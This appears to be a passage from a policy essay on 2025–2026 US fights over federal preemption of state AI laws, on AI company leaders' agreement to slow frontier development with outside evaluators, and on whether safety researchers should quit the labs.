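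The coalition against a federal ban on state AI laws held easily in December 2025. According to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*, child-safety groups, Bannon's allies, AI safety advocates and the left stayed united because the ban's supporters offered no meaningful federal rules to replace the state ones. The coalition defeated the bill, but on December 11 Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denying some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones.

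The White House took a smarter approach in March. Neil Chilson, a Republican and former Federal Trade Commission official, described its framework as "an attempt to build a larger tent", according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). Blackburn called it a roadmap. Republican leaders also considered attaching preemption to a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. Child-safety groups might then have had to oppose their own bills to oppose preemption.

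The June draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan tested the safety groups instead, by offering stricter audits than those in Illinois. Unions, consumer advocates and a House Democratic commission objected within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The safety groups were less united. Public Citizen called the bill disastrous, while Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its bipartisan sponsorship but opposed the preemption clause, according to Clubic's *L'IA provoque un bras de fer inédit* (2026). Despite their differences over the bill, they still agreed about preemption, which was all the coalition required.

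State officials remained opposed. On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). One was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose own safety bill had died after the White House objected to it. State lawmakers are natural members of such a coalition because preemption threatens their power, whatever they think about AI.

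In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned the safety provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which did find nonprofit support. Trahan's office quoted nine organisations praising it. One supporter, Fathom, had sponsored California's law on independent evaluators and wanted the government to have more power to make companies fix gaps early (Fathom, 2026). Nobody has shown that Fathom was part of the 2025 coalition, so its support is not evidence that it defected.

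In November, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would preserve state laws stronger than the federal rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). This "floor preemption" removes much of what the coalition opposed, but someone would still have to decide which state laws counted as stronger. At a December 1 panel, Fiefia still objected to the proposed three-year freeze, while EPIC's Alan Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

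The November elections may make the coalition harder to hold together. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. A blanket ban on state laws is therefore less likely to pass, and coalition members who no longer fear one will have less reason to overlook their differences. They may also have to decide what a federal law should contain, which they could avoid while they were only blocking one.

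### Rivals agree to slow down

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that soon had more than 1,200 signatures. They warned that AI could soon automate AI research and advance faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" that research. Signers included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

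Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, helped organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode only a year earlier, but that legal fight evidently did not stop Encode from working with OpenAI's staff.

The signers agreed on little beyond the request. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity had to slow the race to survive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned response to a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive.

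The letter's wording was broad enough for all of them. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signers asked for the ability to intervene later, not for an intervention now, and that the letter did not spell out the worst dangers. That made it easy to sign, but it also makes a signature weak evidence of whether the signer would support an actual slowdown. Both companies could welcome the letter without changing their plans. OpenAI replied that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

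Six weeks later the companies' leaders went further. On September 12, Amodei published an essay arguing that developers should slow down to give safety work time to catch up. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis endorsed it within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown. In 2023 Amodei had not thought slowing down made much sense, but he now argued that the models had become far more dangerous.

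| Condition | July letter | September agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow shared goal | Yes, developing tools for a possible slowdown | Slower development, with no agreed pace |
| Outside threat | AI advancing beyond human control | The same, plus tougher rules from Congress |
| Credible commitments | None beyond a signature | Outside evaluators promised by Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Rules for decisions and money | None | None |
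| Cost to members' identity | Low, since staff signed personally | Higher, since the companies had presented themselves as rivals in a race |

The leaders had different ideas about how to slow down. Amodei wanted evaluators inside companies, shared safety standards for the leading developers and limits on the rate of progress. Musk had suggested that rivals review one another's models before release, and Hassabis wanted an industry-wide standards body (Sharma, 2026, *From AI race to AI brakes*). These ideas could work together, but someone would have to decide what happens if, for example, a rival judges a model unsafe and the standards body does not.

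Commitments are the weakest point, because each company gains by speeding up while the others wait. Suppose a company would gain 20 by secretly breaking an agreed pace, but would lose 50 if the others found out and started racing again. It would expect to gain from cheating if the chance of discovery were below 40%. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, and Amodei described teams with offices, badges and company laptops. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Such evaluators might well notice a secret training run, but the promises set no limit on training, so at first the evaluators would have had no agreed pace to check.

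David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Asking companies to give something up is a fair way to test their sincerity, and more useful than Sacks's later complaint about Amodei's plan for legislation. But a company's refusal to slow down unilaterally would not prove bad faith. The July signers had said competition stopped companies from doing so, which is why they wanted an agreement covering everyone.

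Altman delayed OpenAI's share offering, saying that the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better while privately owned. He also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Without an exemption, competitors who agree to hold back their products can break competition law, so that claim is more convincing for safety measures each company can take alone than for a joint limit on progress.

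Amodei admitted that the American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese developers. If that lead were eight months, a year's delay would leave them four months behind, assuming the Chinese developers kept the same pace. Any company that expected this would have a reason to leave the agreement early. In the model with a company and two groups, an alliance was unstable when some of its members could do better outside it. A competitor that never joined could also make this agreement unstable.

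Fear of regulation may also be holding the companies together. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first could be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to force a pause. If so, the agreement could weaken when political pressure eases. By November, Amodei was proposing to write a waiting period into law, perhaps because he doubted that voluntary promises would be enough.

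### Leaving the companies

Some employees had already stopped trying to change their companies from inside. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that others had resigned with similar warnings before, but this time important staff who remained at Anthropic publicly agreed. Their agreement made the resignation harder to dismiss as one unhappy employee's opinion. Amodei published the essay three days later, though he had signed the July letter well before Coxon left and may already have been writing the essay.

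On October 8, Yoshua Bengio (2026), one of the founders of deep learning, published an open letter in Transformer urging employees who put safety first to leave the frontier AI companies. He argued that safety work there was not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He noted that Altman and Amodei had given the UN Security Council warnings much like his own, but said they had not done enough about the danger. He also doubted that governments would regulate in time.

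Bengio acknowledged that employees have far more information and resources than the public, which is the best reason to stay. But he was recruiting as well as giving advice. He wants people to join independent efforts such as LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he founded to build safer AI, which had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany. He was open about this interest, and it doesn't make his argument wrong.

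Hirschman's work partly supports both sides. He criticised officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in government, where their superiors could tolerate their doubts and continue the war. An AI company could co-opt its safety staff in the same way, by citing their employment as evidence of responsibility while ignoring their advice.

But employees who leave can no longer influence the company from inside. If 30 of a company's 100 researchers put safety first and half of them go, the share falls from 30% to about 18%, unless the company hires replacements with the same priority. OpenAI's employees helped push Greg Brockman to end his donations to a super PAC, and they could hardly have done that after resigning. The July letter also had force because its signers still worked at the companies, which made their criticism more surprising than it would have been from a thousand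 former employees.

A threat to leave can work better than leaving. If fifty researchers promised to resign unless their company accepted outside evaluators, managers could keep them by agreeing. Once the researchers have left, the company can no longer win them back by changing its policy, although their departure may still frighten managers into listening to those who remain. Bengio's advice makes most sense for employees who have already threatened to leave, or who believe that no concession their company would make could be enough.

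Where departing researchers go next also matters. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August and announced that he would join METR. *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026) reports that Benton wanted "to ensure the public is informed" about the risks and called for companies to report near-misses and accept independent checks. He would bring METR a detailed understanding of how such a company works, which few outside evaluators have.
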